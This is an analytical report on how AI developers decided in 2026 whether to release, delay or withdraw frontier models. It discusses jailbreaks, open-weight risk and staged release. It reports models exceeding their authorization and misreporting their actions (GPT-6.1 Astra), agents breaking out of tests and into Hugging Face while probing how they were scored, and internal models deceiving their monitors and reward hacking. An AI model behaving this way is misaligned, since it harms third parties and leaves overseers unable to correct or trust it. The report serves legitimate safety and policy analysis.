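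Three weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The company had pushed back some launches as a result.

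The announcement can be consistent with the confidence of 9 November, because the same classifiers can be strong enough for Fable 5.2 and too weak for a model that would do more damage with whatever got past them. For example, if a filter misses one dangerous request in 1,000, and the model completes 5% of the requests that get through, an attacker succeeds once in 20,000 attempts. If a new model completes half of them, the attacker succeeds once in 2,000 attempts with the same filter. To keep the risk constant, a developer would need a filter that misses only one dangerous request in 10,000.

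Anthropic's reasoning is close to the view that developers must judge every model afresh. The company had recently judged its safeguards adequate but did not apply that judgment to the next model. Outsiders can't tell how close the decision was, or whether the company already knew on 9 November that it would have to delay the next launch. Amodei wrote only that the pause was recent.

#### Three delays that are easy to confuse

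Amodei's essay described three separate delays:

- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve.
- It delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, limiting how staff could use it while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- It moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the initial stage of training, before the company teaches a model how to behave as an assistant.

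Some reports treated the release pause and the pretraining delay as one event. Johnson wrote that Anthropic was pausing the release of its latest model and that this gave researchers six more weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Scripps News and Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* distinguished the two.

Six weeks is the minimum delay to the training of a model that does not exist yet. A model whose pretraining begins in January still has to go through the rest of its training and its safety tests, so the delay does not imply that a new frontier model will be released in mid-January. The separate release pause applies to models that Anthropic would otherwise have launched, and it ends when the company meets a condition rather than on a set date. Anthropic might improve its classifiers before mid-January, or it might take much longer.

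Anthropic also gave different reasons for the delays. It paused general release because it had found a specific shortcoming in its protection against misuse. According to the Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, no security incident had prompted the pretraining delay, which Amodei described as a way to hold the company to a higher standard. Business Today reports that Anthropic was moving well over 100 people into security, alignment and monitoring, and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, while smaller research projects continued.

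Neither measure was a halt in AI development, which Amodei still considers infeasible and undesirable. The pause applied to new models, and there is no public sign that the company had changed its mind about those already on sale.

### Astra, its successor and the cheaper models

In April, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, largely because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws without help. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on general release in September, even though it had the same ability and was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

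OpenAI had taken some extra time, and had paused part of its training in August to strengthen its controls. It then released the model, Astra, in stages, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Standart's report *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. A limited number of organisations received it on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT subscribers and software developers were to follow within days. OpenAI did not announce access for people on its free plan. The public version refused the more advanced hacking tasks, such as building a working attack to prove that a flaw is real.

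The two companies' policies were therefore more similar than they appeared in the headlines. By September, both sold a highly capable model to the public with its hacking skills restricted, and both gave selected defenders fuller access. The main difference between Astra and Mythos Preview was that OpenAI believed it had adequate safeguards at launch.

OpenAI added two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the third or fourth week of September. On 28 September, 25 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, had named shortcomings only in the model's behaviour.

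CBS News reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was also better than earlier models at avoiding what Jain called "laziness", or giving up when it ran into difficulties. Jain described a trade-off between this and staying within scope. For example, a model asked to update a customer database might find that its password no longer works. A lazy model would stop, while a persistent one would look for another way in and might use a password that nobody had authorized it to use. Training a model to overcome obstacles can also teach it to get around those that its users put there on purpose.

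The Wall Street Journal's harsher account, relayed by Rai, described more deceptive behaviour than in the previous Astra, and tests in which the new model did not accurately disclose what it had done. That would make overstepping much more serious, because users can't correct an action they don't know about. In an invented example, a model oversteps in 1% of tasks and discloses it nine times out of ten, which leaves users unaware of an overstep in one task in 1,000. If its successor oversteps twice as often and discloses it only seven times out of ten, that rises to six in 1,000.

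Reporters disagreed about how final the decision was. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) called it a delay, while Rai wrote that OpenAI had shelved its plans. Jain's statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests it fell only slightly short, which would be consistent with either account.

The timing also makes the decision hard to interpret. OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference, where a new flagship model would have been useful. But that was also the day before technology executives met President Trump in Washington, and the week after OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models because its agents had exceeded their instructions. Releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its authorization would have been unusually embarrassing that week. OpenAI might have made a different decision from the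 same test results at a quieter time, although there is no public evidence that it would have.

#### What happened to the rest of the range

On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a spokesperson said the company would release other models soon, Israel National News reported. By 27 October, OpenAI was selling two other GPT-6.1 models, Sol and Terra. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that Terra can operate desktop software and went to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users of OpenAI's work and coding products, and to outside developers.

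Although Terra was cheap, OpenAI rated it Critical in cybersecurity, like GPT-6 Astra, and kept the protections it had built for that model. OpenAI also considered Terra more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra, to stay within scope and to be honest about its limitations and the obstacles it met. These are close to the qualities that GPT-6.1 Astra had lacked. OpenAI compared Terra only with GPT-5.6 Terra, so the comparison doesn't show how much better Terra behaved than the model OpenAI had just shelved.

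OpenAI recommended GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra for the most complex coding tasks. In late October, a customer who wanted OpenAI's best model for difficult programming could choose either of those, but not GPT-6.1 Astra.

This makes it hard to judge a whole family of models at once. OpenAI's largest 6.1 model could overstep its authorization without the others doing so, and OpenAI evidently thought the others were good enough to sell.

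OpenAI continued the Astra line after this decision. By early December it had also released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first released model to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had presumably concluded that the model met the standard of behaviour that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed. The higher rating did not prevent its release, just as a Critical rating had not prevented the release of GPT-6 Astra.

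No single measure separates the models the two companies released from those they withheld. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model but withheld it because of what it could do. OpenAI had already released a model with dangerous abilities, but withheld the next one because of how it behaved. Forecasts based only on danger ratings would have predicted trouble for GPT-6 Astra, and forecasts based only on alignment would have predicted the release of Mythos Preview.

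### Google and Meta

Google's decisions are less informative because its reasons are less clear. United Daily News' *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model* (2026) reported that Google had shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro. A company may shelve a model because it is unsafe, because it performs poorly, or because a better one is nearly ready. The shelving therefore can't count as a safety decision without a documented reason.

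Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September and restricted access at first, as Business Today noted in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Again, the restriction might reflect caution or a shortage of computing power. If Google was being cautious, it did not stay cautious for long. According to Freedom Bunker, a website hostile to Amodei's proposals, Google had rolled out four Gemini 4 models by 18 November, ending with Gemini 4 Neon.

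Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). In August, Meta had disclosed that Muse hacked another company after a misconfigured security test gave it internet access. The incident may have contributed to the delay, but the dates alone don't establish that.

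KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI between July and September. Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May, and announced its next frontier model 12 days later. The incidents evidently did not lead the companies to the same decision about their next models, though Google may have strengthened Gemini's safeguards in the meantime.

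### Employees who doubt that the next models can be released

On 24 November, six days before Anthropic announced its pause, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release the models they were developing. The article drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some of them wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies. Others questioned whether the companies should train new ones at all. Others thought the problems could be fixed.

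The sources worried mostly about control. Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and a capable model can learn to get the reward by cheating. The sources also described advanced internal models that hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than their developers "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

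If the sources are right, the public record will become a worse guide to the next release decision. Reportedly, the unreleased models were far more capable than those on sale, and an Anthropic mathematician had used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. A developer can't learn how such a model will behave from customers' experience with its current ones, so it would rely mainly on internal tests, and the model may be good at deceiving testers.

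In response to the concerns, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The break-in at Hugging Face supports Anthropic's point about internal models, which is a reason for stronger controls on internal use. That point does not make a general release safer, because a release adds the risks of public use to the existing ones.

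Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that the companies were also considering a partial release, in which they would offer the most advanced systems only through particular applications for businesses, scientists or mathematicians. A customer might then be able to ask for a proof or an analysis without having a general-purpose agent to use for any task. This would take the division between Fable and Mythos further and make "will they release the next model?" even harder to answer with a yes or no.

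It is hard to know how much weight the article deserves. The sources are anonymous, so readers can't check what they work on or whether they have seen the models they describe. IBTimes UK also points out that Axios gave no response from executives to the employees' specific fear that their leaders would put profit before safety. Two dozen people are enough to show that there was a real argument inside the companies that went beyond one disgruntled team, but not how many employees agreed, since alarmed employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than those who are content.

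Anthropic's stated reason for its pause does not confirm the employees' concern. Amodei said the company's classifiers were not good enough at stopping misuse by people, while the employees were worried about models that deceive their human supervisors, a problem that better misuse classifiers would do little to solve. His essay also mentioned a model whose internal use Anthropic had limited while it improved monitoring, which is closer to what Axios described. Representative Greg Casar argued that the public should hear from the employees directly, and sworn testimony from named people would be better evidence than either side has offered so far.

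### How well one decision predicted the next

| Model and date | Released before | What had changed | Main stated reason | Access and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April | Opus 4.6 | Much better at hacking | Hacking ability | Chosen partners only |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June | Opus 4.8; Mythos Preview to partners | New safeguards on the public version | Safeguards good enough for public use | Fable general; Mythos for partners |
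| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 9 November | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Faster, cheaper, better at finding flaws | Safeguards as robust as before | Fable general; Mythos mainly for verified organisations |
| Anthropic's next frontier models, announced 30 November | Fable 5.2 | More capable | Misuse classifiers not good enough | General release paused |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | GPT-5.6 Sol | First at Critical in cybersecurity | Safeguards sufficient | Staged, then general |
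| GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | GPT-6 Astra | More persistent, but exceeded its authorization | Behaviour below the company's bar | Not released |
| GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra, by 27 October | GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna | Terra much cheaper than Astra | Terra keeps Astra's protections | Released |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, by early December | GPT-6 Astra | First at High for self-improvement | Not documented | Released |
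| Gemini 3.5 Pro | Earlier Gemini models | Not documented | Not documented | Shelved |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September | Earlier Gemini models | New frontier model | Not documented | Restricted at first |
| Muse, delay cited in September | Earlier Muse models | Not documented | Safety and security | Delayed |

Releasing one model did not guarantee that its successor would be released. Opus 4.6 was on sale when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, and GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than four weeks when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Withholding a model did not rule out a later release either. Anthropic sold a Mythos-class model nine weeks after deciding the first one was unsuitable for the public, and OpenAI returned to the Astra line with version 6.2.

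An earlier release could still have been a useful sign, though not a guarantee, that the next model would be released. One way to check is to count the decisions about a next model at the top of each company's range, meaning the Mythos and Fable models at Anthropic and the Astra models at OpenAI. There were eight, counting the models affected by Anthropic's pause as one and a release to partners alone as a refusal. Five ended in a release (Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra) and three did not.

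Someone who put a 90% chance on release every time would have forecast worse than someone who claimed to know nothing and said 50% every time. A common measure of forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. The 90% forecasts would have scored 0.31, and the 50% forecasts 0.25.

The eight cases do not support the idea that releasing one model makes a developer more likely to release the next. In six cases the developer had released the previous model, and in three of those six it also released the next one. In the other two cases, Fable 5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the developer had withheld the previous model but released the next one. Releases were therefore more common after a refusal than after a release, but this is very weak evidence of a real pattern. If five releases fell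 at random among the eight decisions, both of those two would be releases about 36% of the time.

One plausible reason a refusal might come before a release is that a company holding back a flagship model knows what is wrong with it, has customers waiting, and can put its staff to work on the problem. Anthropic, for example, needed safeguards against hacking and built some. But a release reveals little about what problems the next model will have.

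It is easier to predict that a company will release another model than to predict which model it will be. Apart from the pause at the end of the year, Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing something every few weeks, including cheaper models such as Terra. OpenAI launched another model in October 2026, but it was not GPT-6.1 Astra, as the company had planned. The view that commercial pressure keeps releases coming explains the steady pace well, but it is a poor guide to which models a company will decide not to release.

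Eight decisions can't establish much. Even if they were a fair sample, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying chance of a release would run from about 24% to 91%. They aren't a fair sample, because they come from two companies in one year, and several followed the same run of hacking incidents, public alarm and political attention. If that climate made both companies more cautious in the autumn, their refusals partly share a cause and aren't fully independent evidence.

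Outsiders also hear mainly about models that were withheld after their release had been publicly planned. Reporters learned about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI was close to launching it. A model that fails its tests a few months earlier may never get a public name. If the two companies had quietly abandoned five other top models during the year, the share of top models they released would fall from five in eight to five in 13, or 38%.

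The reasons in the table also come from the companies themselves. A safety problem, high running costs and weak demand can all count against the same launch, and a company can choose which to announce. More cases like these wouldn't show whether the decisions were right. Fable 5 might have been fine without some of its safeguards, and GPT-6.1 Astra might have served millions of customers without serious trouble.

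## Whether a mistaken release can be undone

Some of the release decisions of 2026 may have been wrong, and the harm from a mistaken release depends partly on how quickly someone can withdraw the model. A developer that can withdraw a model within days can reasonably release it on weaker evidence of safety than one that can never withdraw it.

In an invented example, releasing a model would bring $200 million of benefits, but the model may have a hidden flaw that lets criminals do $10 million of damage a day. If the developer would find and fix the flaw within 40 days, the damage would be at most $400 million, so releasing the model is worthwhile if the flaw is less than 50% likely. If nobody could withdraw the model and criminals used it for 1,000 days, the damage would be $10 billion, and the flaw would have to be less than 2% likely for the release to be worthwhile.

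| Form of access | What the developer can do after finding a mistake | What it can't take back |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Stop the model, tighten its controls, search its logs | Anything the model has already done to other systems |
| Limited release | The same, and drop individual partners | What partners have already learned or built |
| General release through an app or interface | Block kinds of request, suspend accounts or the whole model | Answers and code that users have saved |
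| Open weights | Publish a safer version and ask people to switch | The copies |

Every request to a hosted model passes through servers the developer controls, so a new filter applies to all users at once. The developer keeps that control only while the weights stay secret, because anyone who stole them could run the model elsewhere, as with an open release. Anthropic has begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

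Withdrawing a hosted model is reversible. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so it can bring a model back if a suspension turns out to be unnecessary, though it will have lost time and customers' goodwill.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general release on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received an order signed by the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, without an export licence. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

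Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model then identified a number of software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the Commerce Department justified the order partly by the risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

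Anthropic complied but thought the order unjustified. It distinguished a narrow jailbreak, which unblocks one behaviour, from a universal one, which unblocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and Anthropic expected that narrow ones existed for every model on the market. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, developers would have to stop releasing new models almost entirely.

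Anthropic also tested whether the technique gave an attacker anything new. Several less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If these results are right, suspending Fable 5 took very little away from attackers. But the tests covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. An official could reasonably have worried that a method that got past the safeguards once might work on something worse, and the government had to decide before Anthropic had finished its tests.

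Customers noticed the suspension immediately because new sessions switched to another Claude model, running Fable 5 sessions ended in errors, and software that called Fable 5 directly stopped working, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). The British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said that the suspension had affected customers in the UK and raised the question of technological sovereignty. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued the US government to overturn the order.

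On 26 June the government let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, after the Commerce Department had reassessed the risk of their reaching the wrong hands, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July after being unavailable for about 19 days. It had been available for three days before that.

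The main technical change was a new classifier. Anthropic reported that it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong. Their assessment of the old safeguards makes it harder to call the original release a mistake.

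Anthropic also made promises about later models. It would give government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for how severe a jailbreak is. The scale would consider four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
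- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first of these. With a shared scale, the two sides might have argued about the score before anyone turned off the model.

The episode shows that a company can withdraw a hosted model worldwide within about a day. It isn't evidence that withdrawal comes soon enough to prevent harm, because Anthropic said it had received no report of a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. Anthropic was fairly well placed to check, since it kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. When the suspension ended, it could still have examined all three days of use.

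It was also an easy case in some ways, because customers had had only three days to build on Fable 5 and Anthropic could send them to Opus 4.8. A hospital or bank that had relied on a model for a year would find switching harder, and the developer would face much more pressure to leave the model running.

A developer that might be unwilling to withdraw a flawed model needs more evidence of safety before releasing it. In the invented example, if there is a 20% chance that the developer gives in to its customers and leaves the flawed model up for all 1,000 days, the expected damage from a flaw rises from $400 million to $2.3 billion. The release is then worth making only if the chance of a flaw is below about 9%, down from 50%. Anthropic did not volunteer to withdraw Fable 5, and argued against the recall while carrying it out. It may have been right about the danger, but a developer with a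 worse model would have the same reasons to argue.

The government's power to force a withdrawal is uncertain too. Mayer Brown describes the order as unprecedented, since the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. Three of the department's own advisory opinions had also held that using software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now. The order also came during a wider conflict, as the Defence Secretary had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March. Anthropic favours a legal power to block unsafe releases, but objected that this order had not followed a transparent process based on technical facts.

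### Open weights and the gpt-oss test

No government order could have recalled Fable 5 if Anthropic had published its weights. OpenAI faced this problem in 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In July, a week before the planned release, Altman postponed the launch for further safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, saying that the company can't pull weights back once they are out.

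OpenAI's researchers assumed that somebody would try to make gpt-oss dangerous, so they tried it themselves. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes their method, malicious fine-tuning. The researchers trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests. To make it as capable as possible in biology, they trained it further on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it to solve "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

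The resulting models still did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its High threshold in both areas. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI released it on 5 August 2025.

This is the right kind of evidence for an open release because the conclusion holds even if every safeguard fails. A developer whose model reaches High or Critical can't use the same argument, and has to show that the safeguards will survive attempts to remove them. But the test measured only what OpenAI could get out of gpt-oss in the summer of 2025, and repeating it can't fix that. Somebody with better training methods in 2028 will be working with the same weights, and if they get the model to High or Critical, OpenAI can't undo the release.

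A safe release through an interface is weak evidence that releasing the weights would be safe, because it only shows how the model performs with its safeguards in place. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable's safeguards keep the public from using its hacking skills, which Anthropic considers better than any other model's. If Anthropic published the weights of Fable 5 after a year without incident, people who removed the safeguards would have something close to Mythos 5, which the public had never used.

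A hosted model's good record may be weak evidence that its weights are safe to release. Suppose 1,000 people seriously try to misuse the model in a year, classifiers stop 99% of them before the model answers, and none of the 1,000 succeeds. The 95% upper bound on an attacker's chance of success is then about 0.3%. But only ten of those people got past the classifiers, and ten failures give an upper bound of 26%. The second bound is the relevant one for open weights, because anyone who downloads the model can use it without the classifiers.

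Researchers have tried to build safeguards that stay in the weights. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of several small models. When later trained on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, these models resisted learning the missing material far better than models whose developers had added safeguards after the main training. But they could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt, for example with a search tool. OpenAI's testers gave gpt-oss a similar tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, still concluded that safeguards on open models are easier to remove than those on hosted ones. A developer that publishes weights should therefore expect some users to run the model without its safeguards.

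### Harm from models that nobody released

A developer has the most control over a model that never leaves the company, but models in an internal test still broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The unreleased model that OpenAI considers mainly responsible was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

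OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, but it first had to notice what they were doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) describes how OpenAI finally learned that it was responsible. After an internal investigation, it asked for the credentials involved to be revoked and found that they already had been. The ability to shut down a model had helped very little, because somebody else cut off the access before OpenAI knew about the problem.

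OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Better isolation alone would therefore solve only part of the problem, because the models would still be inclined to look for ways to escape it.

Other unreleased or unfiltered systems also carry risks. Anthropic disclosed in an August risk report that it had an internal model, "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and which it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The report also revealed that over eleven months the company had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its filters against biological weapons, a safeguard that the public version would have had, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million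 contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are easier to vet than the public, but at that volume a company can't rely on knowing what every one of them is doing.

These cases all fit Anthropic's point that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The company's own staff may still be unable to use it safely. Amodei's proposed law would regulate internal use too and make companies disclose serious incidents, according to Mynavi News.

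Some people conclude instead that companies shouldn't hold models back from the public for long while using them internally. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. By late June, staff had been using the first version for four months, and the piece argues that it wasn't capable enough to pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. The piece accepts that waiting had some benefits but argues that the costs were greater.

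This argument is strongest when the danger is what the model might do by itself, because internal use already exposes the company and its neighbours to that danger. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview largely because other people might use it for hacking, and a general release without adequate safeguards would have given those people access to it. That could have caused a lot of damage, even if it fell well short of a global catastrophe.

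### Releasing in stages on less evidence

Supporters of staged release argue that a developer can sensibly start with weaker evidence about a model because less is at stake. In the invented example at the start of this section, opening the model to 1% of its users for the first 40 days would reduce a flaw's damage from $400 million to $4 million, if damage is proportional to use. The developer would also learn about the flaw before the other 99% got access.

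Governments seem to find the argument persuasive. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, another AI developer released its new models to only a small group of partners at first, because the US government had asked it to. The developer had told the government who the partners were, and expected to broaden access within weeks.

The argument is weaker for open weights, but it still partly holds. When OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages, it could stop after any stage but could not undo the releases it had already made.

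Critics reply that some harms happen before anyone can cut off access. If an attacker can get a working exploit from a model in one afternoon, suspending the model on the third day won't remove the exploit from the attacker's computer. And if the $10 billion of damage in the example came from a single attack in the first week, releasing a hosted model would require the same evidence as releasing an open one, enough to show that the chance of the flaw is below 2%.

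A small first stage reduces this risk because fewer attackers get access, but it may provide almost no evidence about the next stage. Suppose one user in a million would try to build a biological weapon, and the developer starts with 10,000 users. There is only about a 1% chance that any of them would try, so the first stage will almost certainly pass without an attempt, whether or not the model could help with one. If the developer then opens the model to ten million users, it should expect about ten of them to try, and it will know hardly more than it did at the start about what happens when they do.

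Releasing a model in stages is a poor reason to accept less evidence about a rare attack that needs to succeed only once. To guard against such an attack, the developer has to have skilled people try to misuse the model before the first stage, and delay the release if the results aren't good enough.
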